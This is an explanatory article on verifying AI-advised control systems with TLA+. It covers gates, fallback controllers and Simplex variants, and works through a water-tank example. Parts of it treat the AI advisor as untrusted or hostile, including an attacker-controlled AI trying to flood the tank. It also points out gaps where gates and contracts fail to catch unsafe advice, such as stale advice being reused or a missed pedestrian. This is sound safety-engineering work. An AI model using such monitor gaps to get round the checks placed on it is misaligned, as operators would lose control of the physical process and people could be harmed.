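# Verifying the safety of AI-advised control systems with temporal logic and TLA+

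## Controllers that take advice from AI, and the logic used to check them

An AI-advised control system controls a physical process, such as a power grid or a water supply, and may accept or reject suggestions from an AI component. Engineers can rarely prove much about what a large neural network will suggest, but they can often prove something about the parts around it, so they usually try to show that the system stays safe whatever the AI suggests. One way is to write a small mathematical model of the system, state the safety requirements in temporal logic (a logic for statements about what happens over time), and have a program search the model for a run that violates them. TLA+, a specification language designed by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, is a common notation for such models.

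*Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes a recent example of such a controller, a prototype for a simulated power grid with 48 generators and 233 transmission lines. The grid is a reduced model of the network in the north-eastern United States and its neighbours. Every tenth of a second, a neural network reads the last 3.2 seconds of grid data and proposes a power output for each generator. The proposal then has to pass two checks. The first uses a linear approximation to estimate how much power each line would carry, and rejects the proposal if any line would exceed its emergency rating. The second simulates the grid's frequency one second ahead, treating all the generators as a single large machine. It rejects the proposal if the frequency would fall to 59.4 hertz, where the grid starts cutting off customers, or change faster than 0.5 hertz per second. If either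 check rejects the proposal, a conventional controller of the kind grids already use sets the generators' output for that step.

In 22 simulated episodes of 40 seconds each, the checks rejected 0.78 per cent of the network's proposals. Shamseldein had trained the network on a version of the grid with reduced inertia (inertia is the resistance of heavy spinning generators to changes in frequency, and wind turbines supply little of it). When the grid had its original inertia, the checks rejected 99.9 per cent of proposals. Shamseldein reports that the frequency held and no limit was broken, as the design is meant to ensure, but the conventional controller was in control nearly all the time.

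The simulations are weaker evidence for the checks than they look. The simulator balanced supply against demand at every step, which kept the frequency near 60 hertz under every controller, so the runs barely tested the frequency check. Of 20 simulated line failures, 19 gave no result because the power-flow solver did not converge. Shamseldein's two descriptions of the second check also differ slightly. The prose includes the limit on how fast the frequency may change, but the pseudocode tests only how low the frequency falls. The rate limit triggered the second check's rejections in the benchmark, so a programmer who worked from the pseudocode would have left out the test that produced them. This does little harm in a research prototype, but developers of a working grid controller would want to catch the discrepancy before writing the code, and a formal specification is one way to do that.

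### Advice and control

The neural network in this design is the *advisor*, the untrusted AI component that suggests control actions or settings. The two checks form the *gate*, the trusted component that accepts or rejects each piece of advice, also called a decision module, monitor or switch. The conventional controller is the *fallback controller*, which acts when the gate rejects advice or when advice is missing or stale (older than the gate allows). The grid is the *plant*, the control engineering term for the physical process under control. This arrangement is much older than the current interest in AI. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which switches from an advanced controller to a trusted one.

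An AI's output counts as advice here if it has no physical effect until another component accepts it. At Google's data centres, that component changed from a human to a program while the AI's job stayed much the same. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that from 2016 recommended cooling settings to human operators, who vetted them and carried them out. The operators found this too much work. In the later version, the AI's actions went from the cloud to the data centre every five minutes, and the local control system verified them against its own constraints before applying them, with conventional rules as a backup. Gamble and Gao call this direct control, which it is in the everyday sense, but it is still advice by the definition above because the local system could reject the AI's actions. When a program does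 the checking, the system's safety depends on the program's rules being right, because it can't reject a setting for a reason that nobody wrote down, as a human operator can.

Government guidance makes a similar distinction. On 3 December 2025, the NSA (2025) announced a joint guide for operators of critical infrastructure from the cybersecurity agencies of seven countries. The guide, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA and ASD's ACSC), separates passive AI systems, whose recommendations can go through an existing approval process, from active ones that influence control directly. The agencies urge caution with active systems because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also want every AI-enabled process to have a failsafe that reverts to traditional automation or manual operation, and they say that large language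 models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". A language model could still serve as an advisor under that rule, provided that the gate alone makes the safety decision.

One grid prototype does use a language model in this way. In *TwinGridShield* (2026), the model has no credentials for the equipment, and every command it proposes goes first to a monitor that predicts the command's effect on the grid. The design assumes nothing about the model except that its commands are well formed. If the monitor rejects a command, the system takes no action on the grid, lists the limits the command would have violated, and refers the matter to a human operator or a separately certified controller.

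### The water tank

Grids are too large to reason about on paper. A water tank with a pump is small enough, and it has all four parts.

The tank's level is a whole number that starts at 0 and must never exceed 9. In each cycle the pump adds 0, 1 or 2 units of water and demand removes 0 or 1, except that the level cannot fall below 0. The advisor suggests a pump rate. The gate uses the latest advice if it is a valid rate (0, 1 or 2) and at most 2 cycles old, and the measured level is at most 7. Otherwise the fallback controller sets the pump to 0. Each cycle has three steps, taken in order by the advisor, the gate and the plant. The sensor measures the level exactly.

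This short description leaves some points open. Advice that arrives in the current cycle has age 0, so a single suggestion can drive the pump for at most three cycles. "The latest advice" means the last thing the advisor sent, valid or not. If the advisor sends a valid rate in one cycle and invalid advice in the next, the gate rejects the invalid advice and does not return to the earlier rate. A designer might reasonably have chosen to return to it, and the English sentence would fit either rule. The fallback also has to set the pump to 0 explicitly. Doing nothing after a rejection, as in *TwinGridShield*, would leave the pump running at its last rate, and the tank would overflow.

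Lamport (2006) says in *TLA+* that knowing where to start is probably the hardest part of writing a specification, and recommends that engineers first write out a single correct run of the system. Here is one for the tank.

| Cycle | Level before | Advisor sends | Age of advice | Gate's decision | Pump | Demand | Level after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | accept | 2 | 0 | 2 |
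| 2 | 2 | nothing | 1 | accept | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | nothing | 2 | accept | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | nothing | 3 | reject: stale | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | accept | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 50 | 0 | reject: not a valid rate | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | 2 | 0 | accept | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 | reject: level above 7 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 | accept | 2 | 0 | 9 |

### Behaviours and properties

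A *state* assigns a value to every variable, such as 6 to the level and 2 to the pump. A *step* is a pair of successive states. A *behaviour* is an infinite sequence of states that represents one conceivable history of the system; the table shows the beginning of one. A *model* describes which states the system may start in and which steps it may take, and so determines a set of behaviours. A model is meant to leave out most of reality, and the tank model omits pipes, pressure and electricity. Lamport compares a specification to a map, since a driver crossing Texas and a prospector looking for helium there need different maps.

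A *property* is a statement that is true or false of a behaviour, and a system has the property if it is true of all the system's behaviours. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, such as the level exceeding 9. A finite run can prove that a system violates a safety property, because once the level reaches 10, nothing later can undo the violation. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, such as a tank with 8 units in it dropping to 7. No finite run can prove that a system violates this property, because the drop may still happen later.

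Most of the effort in control goes into safety properties, but safety alone is easy to satisfy. A gate that rejected all advice would keep the tank at 0 for ever, so it would never overflow. The grid prototype came close to this, rejecting 99.9 per cent of proposals. An engineer who wants the advisor to be useful has to state that as a separate requirement.

Temporal logic gives these statements an exact form. The logician Arthur Prior developed its modern version in the 1950s, and *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) brought it to computing. Earlier work on program correctness had mostly dealt with programs that take an input, compute a result and stop. Pnueli was interested in operating systems and real-time programs, which, like control systems, are meant to keep running. He argued that most of the properties people wanted to prove about programs were of two kinds, invariance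 (a condition holds throughout the run) and eventuality (whenever one situation arises, another will follow). His framework covers any system that moves from state to state in discrete steps, and he mentions programs that drive robots as one case.

Three operators express most of what the tank needs. In the plain-text form that TLA+ tools read, they look like this:

```
[] (level <= 9)                        always
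<> (pump = 2)                          eventually
(turn = "gate") ~> (turn = "plant")    leads to
```

The formula `[]P` is true of a behaviour if `P` holds in every state, and `<>P` is true if `P` holds in at least one state. The formula `P ~> Q` means that whenever `P` holds, `Q` holds then or later. It abbreviates `[](P => <>Q)`, where `=>` is "implies". The first formula is true of every behaviour of the tank. The second is true of only some, because the pump stays at 0 for ever if the advisor never sends anything. The third requires that whenever it is the gate's turn, the plant's turn eventually comes, where the variable `turn` records which part acts next.

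Lamport, recalling the origin of his paper *‘Sometime’ is Sometimes ‘Not Never’*, describes a seminar in the late 1970s at which people got very confused because "always" and "eventually" have their ordinary meanings in Pnueli's logic. In that logic, saying that something is not always true is equivalent to saying that it is eventually false. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a behaviour in which the gate takes a thousand years to act satisfies the third formula. Pnueli saw that engineers would also ask whether a system responds within ten milliseconds or ten seconds, but he set that question aside. The tank's rule on stale advice counts cycles instead of using a clock.

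### The gate's step in TLA+

Lamport developed the Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA) around 1990 and built the language TLA+ on it later in the 1990s. The main simplification is that a specification is almost entirely ordinary mathematics, with very little temporal logic. The engineer describes a single step, and a single "always" operator applies that description to every step of the system's behaviour.

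A formula that describes a step has to refer to two states at once. In TLA+, `pump` is the value in the first state of the step and `pump'` (read "pump prime") is the value in the second. A formula with primed variables is called an *action*, and it is true or false of a step. The tank model has five variables, `level`, `advice`, `age`, `pump` and `turn`. To keep the model finite, a value of 3 in `advice` stands for any output that is not a valid rate, and a value of 3 in `age` stands for any age above 2. The gate treats advice the same way whether it is 3 or 300 cycles old, so the model loses nothing by merging these ages.

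With those conventions, this is the gate's step:

```
Gate ==
  /\ turn = "gate"
  /\ pump' = IF advice \in 0..2 /\ age <= 2 /\ level <= 7
             THEN advice
             ELSE 0
  /\ turn' = "plant"
  /\ UNCHANGED <<level, advice, age>>
```

The symbol `==` means "is defined as", and `/\` means "and". At the start of a line, `/\` works as a bullet, so `Gate` is true of a step when all four bulleted conditions are true of it.

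The first condition, `turn = "gate"`, has no prime, so it concerns only the state before the step. If `turn` has any other value in that state, the whole formula is false and the gate cannot take a step.

The second condition determines the new pump rate. The expression between `IF` and `THEN` contains the gate's three tests: `advice \in 0..2` requires the advice to be 0, 1 or 2, `age <= 2` excludes stale advice, and `level <= 7` requires the measured level to be at most 7. If all three hold, the new pump rate equals the advice; otherwise it equals 0. The fallback controller is simple enough here that the constant after `ELSE` represents it completely.

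The formula `pump' = ...` is an equation that a step either satisfies or does not, rather than an instruction that stores a value. For example, if the level is 8 and the advisor has just sent a 2, a step to a state with the pump at 0 makes `Gate` true, provided the other conditions hold. A step to a state with the pump at 2 makes `Gate` false, so the model does not allow it.

The third condition, `turn' = "plant"`, passes the turn to the plant. Together with the first, it enforces the order of the three steps in a cycle.

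The last condition requires the level, the advice and its age to keep their values. Without it, the gate's step could end with any water level, because a formula that does not mention `level'` puts no restriction on it. In *The Specification Language TLA* (2016), Lamport notes that almost every computer scientist who sees TLA+ suggests getting rid of these clauses. He answers that removing them would shorten most real specifications by less than 5 per cent, and that the redundancy lets the checking program catch the common mistake of forgetting to give a variable its new value.

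The advisor and the plant each have an action of the same shape. The complete specification joins the three actions and adds a starting state:

```
Init == /\ level = 0 /\ advice = 0 /\ age = 3
        /\ pump = 0  /\ turn = "advisor"
Next == Advisor \/ Gate \/ Plant
vars == <<level, advice, age, pump, turn>>
Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars
```

`Init` describes an empty tank with the pump off, the advisor about to act and no usable advice yet (an age of 3 makes the initial advice stale). The symbol `\/` means "or", so a `Next` step is a step by any one of the three parts. `vars` names the list of variables. `Spec` is true of a behaviour if its first state satisfies `Init` and every step satisfies `[Next]_vars`. Lamport gives this as the general form and says that most industrial specifications he has seen have it. The `[]` in the last line is the only temporal operator in the model.

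`[Next]_vars` means "a `Next` step, or a step that leaves every variable in `vars` unchanged". The second kind is called a *stuttering step*. Allowing stuttering steps lets a more detailed model count as an implementation of a less detailed one. On a Microsoft Research page about TLA+, Lamport gives the example of a clock that displays hours, minutes and seconds, which ought to count as a correct implementation of a clock that displays hours and minutes. The hours and minutes do not change for 59 of every 60 ticks, so the specification of the hour-and-minute clock has to allow steps that change neither. Similarly, a detailed model of the tank's software would have many small operations for each gate step, so the model above has to allow steps that leave its variables unchanged.

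`Spec` allows a behaviour to stutter for ever, so it permits a system that stops permanently after the third cycle. Such a system violates no safety property, but it violates `(turn = "gate") ~> (turn = "plant")` if it stops when the gate is due to act. To rule this out, the engineer adds a *fairness* assumption, which requires that a step that stays possible is eventually taken. Here the assumption is `WF_vars(Next)`, where WF stands for weak fairness. Adding it to `Spec` ensures that the turn always passes on.

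The fairness assumption forces the plant's step to happen, but demand in that step can be either 0 or 1, and nothing forces it ever to be 1. The model therefore includes a behaviour in which nobody draws any water, so the requirement that a tank at level 8 eventually drops to 7 fails even with fairness. The model also omits the case in which the software hangs and the pump keeps running, as a real pump would. The plant has to wait for its turn in the model, so the water stops when the gate stops.

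### Invariants and counterexamples

An *invariant* is a condition that is true in every reachable state, meaning every state that some run from the starting state can arrive at. "The level is at most 9" is an invariant of the tank, and this can be proved by hand. The proof uses a form of mathematical induction stated by Pnueli, in which a condition always holds if it holds at the start and every permitted step preserves it. He adds that the condition usually has to be generalised before the argument works, as it does here. If the level is 9, the pump is at 2 and the plant is about to act, the condition holds but the next step can break it. The tank never reaches this state, but `level <= 9` alone does not exclude it.

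The remedy is to prove the stronger condition that the level is at most 9 and, whenever the plant is about to act, the level plus the pump rate is also at most 9. The starting state satisfies this. The advisor's step does not change the level, and the gate acts next, so the condition still holds. The gate's step allows a rate of up to 2 only when the level is 7 or less and sets the rate to 0 otherwise, so the sum is at most 9. The plant's step then produces a level no higher than that sum, because demand can only lower it. The proof assumes nothing about the advisor except that its step does not change the level.

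Finding the stronger condition is hard for larger systems, so engineers more often use a *model checker*, a program that explores the states of a model and looks for a violation of a stated property. Yuan Yu wrote TLC, the original model checker for TLA+, in 1999. To check an invariant, TLC computes the starting states, then every state reachable from them in one step, and repeats this from each new state until it finds no more. Because it visits only reachable states, it can check `level <= 9` directly, without the stronger condition that the hand proof required. The model must be finite and fairly small, which is why the tank's age counter stops at 3.

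If TLC finds a state that violates the invariant, it prints the sequence of states that led there, called a *counterexample*. Engineers tend to value this more than a bare verdict because it shows how the failure happens. Suppose the gate's step contained `level <= 8` instead of `level <= 7`. The shortest counterexample would then take five cycles. In each cycle, the advisor sends a 2, the gate accepts it and demand is 0, so the level rises from 0 to 2, 4, 6, 8 and finally 10. Every piece of advice in that run is fresh and a valid rate, and the only error is the gate's limit.

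## Deciding which parts to trust and how to model the AI

The hand proof that the tank never overflows relied on the gate, the sensor and the model of the plant, but assumed almost nothing about the advisor. The parts that a safety argument relies on are called its *trusted* parts. An error in any of them can invalidate the argument, so designers try to keep them few and simple. The common designs for putting an AI component into a control loop differ mainly in which other parts must be trusted. All of these designs need working sensors, and any proof about them needs an accurate model of the plant.

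| Design | What else has to be correct | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small AI offset around a conventional controller | The conventional controller, under every permitted offset | The AI can change very little |
| Simplex | The gate and the fallback controller | A proof about the fallback; early overrides if that proof is cautious |
| Black-Box Simplex | The gate and one safe plan to start from | A heavy computation in every cycle |
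| Neural Simplex | The same as Simplex, including the rule for switching back | Retraining during operation |
| Synergistic Simplex | The gate, the fallback and any AI output the gate uses | Time for a second attempt |
| Human approval | The human's judgement, every time | Speed, and the proof |

### Offsets, switches and stored plans

The most restrictive design lets the AI only adjust another controller's output. Schöning, Riechmann and Pfisterer (2022), in *AI for Closed-Loop Control Systems*, propose having a conventional controller set each value and letting the AI fine-tune it by at most a fixed amount up or down. They argue that this cap makes it possible to test the design against functional safety requirements.

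Capping each adjustment does not cap their total effect. Suppose the AI in the tank example may raise or lower the pump rate by 1. If it always adds 1 and nobody draws water, the level rises every cycle and eventually passes 9. The conventional controller cannot prevent this because the pump cannot remove water. An adjustment is safe only where the conventional controller can cancel it. Otherwise, the design needs a gate that reduces the permitted adjustment to 0 near the limit.

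The Simplex architecture gives the AI its full range of actions and takes control away when necessary. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes the classic form. The gate switches to the fallback controller if the AI's next action would, within one time step, take the plant out of the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the fallback can guarantee safety. In one of the paper's simulations, the plant is a small rover and the fallback begins by braking. A rover at speed *v* with braking deceleration *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*), which is 0.2 metres at this rover's top speed. The required clearance adds another 0.2 metres and blind spots between sensors add 0.01 metres, so the gate has to act before the nearest obstacle is closer than 0.41 metres.

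The proof for such a system does not involve the AI. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that engineers therefore do not have to repeat the proof when they change the AI, and that a human can take the AI's place. In May 2016, for example, an automatic system of this kind rolled a diving F-16 level and pulled it up after its student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that the guarantee does not hold if the real plant deviates significantly from the model.

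Simplex loses performance when the recoverable region that engineers can prove is smaller than the true one, because the gate then switches to the fallback too early. The tank's fallback sets the pump to 0, which never raises the level, so every level up to 9 is recoverable. A gate that used the whole region would test `level + advice <= 9` and accept a rate of 1 at level 8. The gate in the model tests `level <= 7`, which is also safe but rejects this safe advice.

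Other designs reduce this waste but have their own drawbacks. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, compare them by strength of guarantee, lost performance, computation required and certification effort. A safety filter changes the AI's action by the smallest amount that makes it safe. This requires solving an optimisation problem, which may take too long for complicated plants. Near the safety boundary, the filter can also turn on and off rapidly and wear out the actuators. A blending design applies a weighted average of the AI's command and the fallback's. This gives smoother control but is hard to prove safe, since two conflicting commands can cancel out. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average may go straight into it. A third option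 is to compute, during operation, every state the plant could reach in the near future, which is often too slow for small processors.

Jäger and colleagues choose Simplex and compute recoverable regions for many operating conditions at design time, so the gate only has to assemble the one it needs while the system runs. Its decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. Real-time control has to allow for the worst case, which was about 150 times the average but still under a tenth of the control period.

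*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to prove anything about the fallback controller. In each cycle, the AI proposes one command, and a second controller, also unverified, extends it into a complete plan that ends in something the system can do indefinitely, such as standing still. The gate simulates this plan on a model of the plant and replaces the stored plan only if the new one is safe throughout. It then carries out the first command of the stored plan. The proof is a short induction. The system starts with a safe plan, the gate replaces it only with another safe plan, and what remains of a safe plan after its first command is still safe. The proof holds whatever the two controllers output. If either outputs nothing, the gate can stop waiting after a fixed time and assume a default plan.

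Mehmood and colleagues tried this on simulated F-16s, using neural networks meant to prevent collisions between two aircraft. With the networks alone, two of three aircraft came within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex, set to keep the three aircraft 1,500 feet apart, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the smallest separation was 1,500.5 feet. A margin of half a foot is enough only if the gate's model matches the aircraft almost exactly, which is much easier to achieve in simulation than with real aircraft.

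Computing time also limits how far ahead the gate can look. The simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, and the system made a new decision every two seconds. At that speed, simulating 15 aircraft one after another would let the gate look only about seven seconds ahead before each decision. If a check runs out of time, the gate uses the stored plan, which does not endanger the aircraft but takes control from the AI more often than necessary.

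This design would add little for the tank. The natural plan is to pump at the advised rate once and then at 0 forever, and the gate would check that plan with the same test as before, `level + advice <= 9`. Black-Box Simplex is useful when the recoverable region is harder to describe.

### Giving control back to the AI

In the original Simplex design, the AI stayed disabled after an override until someone re-enabled it. The tank's gate makes a new decision in every cycle, so it returns control automatically. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex design also returns control automatically, for example once a simulation predicts no further override in the near future. While the fallback controls the plant, Neural Simplex retrains the AI, a neural network. The network keeps proposing actions, which are not carried out, and the training penalises those that would have taken the plant out of the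 recoverable region.

The rover needed the fallback in 456 of 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the fallback from 1,000 starting points. The network would have triggered an override in 100 of those runs before retraining and in 8 afterwards. The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so these figures are weak evidence of how the network would perform in unfamiliar surroundings. The safety argument doesn't depend on the improvement, because retraining changes only the untrusted part. If retraining had made the network worse, the gate would have overridden the network more often.

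*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI a second attempt before the gate overrides it. The gate sends the AI the constraint it violated, the AI recomputes its action, and the gate applies the same check to the new action. If that fails too, the fallback acts. In the tank example, a gate that tested `level + advice <= 9` could reject a suggestion of 2 at level 8, return the limit "at most 1", and accept a revised suggestion within that limit. The proof barely changes, since every action still has to pass the check or come from the fallback. However, the second attempt has to fit within the control cycle. In driving simulations where the AI had failed to detect an obstacle in the vehicle's lane, the recomputing system finished 29 of 39 routes (74 per cent).

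Their second change is riskier because it lets the gate use some of the AI's output. A car's gate that cannot detect lane markings may brake for an obstacle in the next lane. In ten runs of each design, using the AI's lane detection raised the share of routes completed past such an obstacle from 0.1 to 0.7, without a collision. Bansal and colleagues let the gate use an AI function only if it is independent of the one the gate checks, meaning that neither passes information to the other. They prove that the gate still protects against a missed obstacle as long as lane detection works.

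That condition matters because the lane and obstacle estimates came from a single neural network reading the same sensors, so one bad input could make both wrong even though neither feeds the other. If both fail, Bansal and colleagues conclude that the risk is higher than with a gate that ignores the AI, but no higher than with no gate. They exclude this case from the guarantee of either design.

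A human who accepts or rejects each suggestion is also a gate, but one that nobody can verify. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing the advice of language models in industrial plants, distinguishes systems that may only advise, systems that may propose actions for human approval, and systems that may act by themselves within fixed limits. Misra and colleagues argue that a correct diagnosis can come with an unacceptable action. For example, a model might correctly identify a loss of cooling in a chemical reactor, then recommend a response that relies on a suspect flow reading or comes too late. An operator who confirms the diagnosis could easily approve the action for that reason. Misra and colleagues do not claim to have shown that their framework suits its intended users.

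A cautious formal model allows the human to accept or reject any suggestion. If the human's decision replaced the gate's tests, the tank could overflow. If the human instead reviews suggestions before they reach the gate, the existing proof still applies, because blocking a suggestion has the same effect on the gate as the AI sending none.

### The advisor as an arbitrary choice

The TLA+ specification of the tank uses an action called `Advisor`. A definition that assumes as little as possible about the AI looks like this:

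```
Advisor ==
  /\ turn = "advisor"
  /\ \/ /\ advice' \in 0..3      \* sends something
        /\ age' = 0
     \/ /\ advice' = advice      \* sends nothing
        /\ age' = IF age < 3 THEN age + 1 ELSE 3
  /\ turn' = "gate"
  /\ UNCHANGED <<level, pump>>
```

The text after each `\*` is a comment. In the first branch, the advisor sends a valid rate or an invalid output (the value 3). In the second, it sends nothing, and the old advice becomes one cycle older. The model therefore allows five steps whenever it is the advisor's turn, and it assigns them no probabilities. A model checker follows all five, so it checks an output that a real AI would produce once in a billion cycles as thoroughly as a common one.

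A property proved for the model therefore holds for any AI behind the same interface. The AI produces some sequence of valid rates, invalid outputs and silences, and the model includes every such sequence. If the level stays at or below 9 in all of them, it does so in the ones this AI produces. The proof covers a retrained AI, a replacement from another company, and an attacker-controlled AI that knows future water demand and tries to flood the tank.

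This works only if the actual equipment has the interface that the model assumes. The last line of `Advisor` asserts that the AI cannot change the level or the pump directly, but model checking cannot establish that this is true of the equipment. The list of outputs must also be complete. *Specifying a multimodal AI orchestrator in TLA+ before implementation*, a post on the TLA+ mailing list, describes the same technique for software that coordinates several AI services. The developers modelled each service as a component that could return any of a defined set of outcomes, such as success or timeout. They checked about 58,000 states of one specification and 30,000 of another, and report finding several critical flaws before they wrote the code. They also mention that a search service may return malformed data. Model checking would miss the effects of malformed data if the model listed only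 success and timeout.

The model can use the single value 3 for every invalid output only if the gate's code treats all those outputs the same way. If the code rejects a rate of 50 but crashes when it receives a word instead of a number, the proof doesn't cover the crash.

Modelling the AI as an arbitrary advisor also makes some desirable properties false in the model. For example, "the level eventually reaches 5" fails because the modelled advisor may stay silent forever, however helpful the real one is. The gate also has to be strict enough to guard against a hostile advisor, even if the real one is competent.

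### Assuming a contract

The alternative is to assume a *contract*, a condition that the advisor's outputs always satisfy. The gate can then do less, but the guarantee holds only if the outputs satisfy the contract.

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, describe such a contract for a language model that adjusts the settings of a fast conventional controller. They assume a known upper limit on the probability that the model's error exceeds any given size. If the controller's output changes only moderately when its settings change, a small error in the settings acts like a small disturbance, which engineers can handle with long-established methods from control theory. Du and Chan call this a design template, not a theorem, and consider the general lack of stability proofs the main open problem in the field. The template does not include a way to establish the limit for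 a particular language model. It also allows occasional errors that are too large. If these occur in 1 call out of 10,000 and the system calls the model once a minute, there will be one about every week.

The tank shows how a contract can fail without any exceptions. Remove the test `level <= 7` from the gate, and assume that the advisor never suggests more than 9 minus the current level. In `Advisor`, the line `advice' \in 0..3` becomes:

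```
advice' \in {a \in 0..2 : level + a <= 9}
```

The tank can overflow even when the advisor keeps this contract, because the contract keeps the suggested rate from taking the level above 9 only in the cycle when the advice is sent, and the gate can reuse that advice later. Suppose the level is 7 and the advisor suggests 2, which the contract allows. The gate accepts it, nobody draws water, and the level rises to 9. In the next cycle the advisor sends nothing. The earlier advice is only one cycle old, so the gate uses it again, and the tank overflows as the level reaches 11.

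The contract restricts advice at the moment the advisor sends it, but the gate may use that advice for three cycles. In Du and Chan's model of a language model in a control loop, the previous settings likewise stay in force when a call fails or times out. Advice can also be out of date when it arrives, because the advisor takes time to compute it. If the advisor uses the level from one cycle earlier, a suggestion of 2 that was safe at level 7 may arrive when the level is already 9.

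An engineer could strengthen the contract so that three cycles of pumping at the suggested rate never take the level above 9. The advisor could then suggest 2 only at level 3 or below, which would make it much less useful. Forbidding silence would also work, but nobody can promise that an AI service on a network will always respond. The gate could instead accept only advice from the current cycle, which would make the original contract sufficient as long as the AI kept it. The simplest repair is to restore the `level <= 7` check, because the safety proof then needs no contract, and there is seldom a good reason to assume a condition that the gate can check at run time.

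Contracts are more useful for showing that a system performs well. Mehmood and colleagues, for example, prove safety without assuming anything about the outputs of the two controllers. They prove separately that the AI's commands always take effect, and for this they do assume good behaviour, including that every command the AI proposes leaves some safe plan available. If the AI breaks that assumption, the system loses performance but stays safe.

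### Verifying interfaces instead of the model

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, extend this reasoning to a research agenda for vehicles, drones and robots. A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model, such as a language model or a model that interprets images. They argue that formal methods should be applied first to the interfaces around such models. Foundation models are very large, their outputs vary, and nobody can specify correct behaviour for most of what they do. Safety properties also tend to concern how perception, planning and physical action work together, so a proof about one model would not establish them. Interfaces, contracts and small checking components are easier to specify and check. If a new model satisfies the same contracts as the old one, engineers may not have to verify the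 whole system again.

Zheng and colleagues do not dismiss the verification of neural networks. They cite work that verified a neural controller together with a model of its plant, including in an emergency braking system. Their claim is about priorities, and it is convincing for an AI that only suggests actions, because proving a theorem about the advisor would not strengthen the tank's proof.

The argument is much weaker for perception. In the proposed design, neural networks turn sensor data into an explicit description of the surroundings, such as a list of objects and their positions, and the runtime monitor checks safety against that description. If the networks miss a pedestrian, the AI planner keeps driving and the monitor detects no violation. Even if the monitor switched to the safe controller, that controller would not brake for the pedestrian if it relied on the same description.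 The car could therefore hit the pedestrian even though every interface met its specification.

Zheng and colleagues list this problem among their main research challenges. They suggest that interfaces should also pass on how uncertain each item is and what evidence supports it. That would help with a doubtful detection, but a pedestrian missing from the description has no entry to attach an uncertainty to. Comparing several sensors might reveal the omission, and Zheng and colleagues also mention consistency between sensors as an open problem.

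The tank has the same weakness if a neural network estimates the level from a camera image. Suppose the level is 9 and the network reports 5. The gate accepts a suggestion of 2, and the level rises to 11. The fallback would have been safe, since it sets the pump to 0 without reading the level, but the gate never switched to it. Modelling the reading as an arbitrary choice does not solve this, because no gate can both keep pumping and guarantee the limit if the reading can be anything. The design therefore needs some contract on the sensor. For example, if the reading is never wrong by more than 1, the gate can restore the guarantee by accepting advice only at a measured level of 6 or less.

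An engineer can choose which component has to satisfy that contract. A simple level gauge is a better candidate than a neural network because its errors are easier to measure and bound. Bansal and colleagues make a similar choice for cars. Their gate runs a geometric method on laser scanner data instead of using the AI's obstacle detection. The method is proven to detect any obstacle above a minimum height, which increases with distance. That relationship determines the highest speed at which the car is guaranteed to stop in time. The proof still assumes that the scanner works and that the obstacles do not move.

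## Specifying fallback behaviour

A requirement for the fallback controller might read "if the AI fails, the system falls back safely". This does not define failure, set a deadline or cover what happens afterwards, so programmers could satisfy it with very different designs, some of them dangerous. An engineer who writes the requirement in temporal logic has to settle each of these points.

For the tank, this takes two new variables. `mode` records whether the gate last used the advice or the fallback controller, and it starts as `"fallback"`. `good` counts the successive cycles in which the gate found no reason to reject the advice, and stops at 3. The possible reasons are invalid advice, stale advice and a high level:

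```
Cause == advice = 3 \/ age = 3 \/ level > 7
```

The one sentence then becomes six properties.

| Requirement in plain words | Formula |
|---|---|
| Whenever there is a cause, the fallback controller is in charge then or later. | `Cause ~> (mode = "fallback")` |
| After three silent cycles in a row, the fallback controller is in charge before the plant acts. | `[](turn = "plant" /\ age = 3 => mode = "fallback")` |
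| From any state in which the fallback controller can take over, it keeps the level at 9 or below. | `Takeover /\ [][FallbackNext]_vars => [](level <= 9)` |
| The advisor regains control only after three good cycles in a row. | `[][mode = "fallback" /\ mode' = "advice" => good' = 3]_vars` |
| Fallback starts only when there is a cause. | `[][mode = "advice" /\ mode' = "fallback" => Cause]_vars` |
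| If from some point on there are no more causes, the advisor eventually regains control and keeps it. | `<>[]~Cause => <>[](mode = "advice")` |

### Triggers and deadlines

A gate that runs only when a message arrives violates the first property. If the advisor stops sending messages, the gate never runs again and the pump keeps its last rate.

The first property can hold even when fallback starts too late to prevent a hazard. Suppose the gate's decisions take effect one cycle late, perhaps because one program makes the decision and another sends the command. Every cause still leads to fallback, so the property holds. But if the level is 8 and the advisor suggests 2, the pump runs at 2 for one more cycle, and with no demand the level reaches 10.

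Counting cycles turns the requirement into a safety property. The variable `age` already counts consecutive silent cycles. When it reaches 3, the second property requires the fallback controller to be in charge before the plant's next step. The late gate violates this property, and a run of a few cycles is enough to prove it. For a cause that has no counter, an engineer can add one that goes up in every cycle in which the cause is present and the fallback controller is not in charge. The property is then that the counter never exceeds some number *N*. For a high level in the tank, *N* has to be 0.

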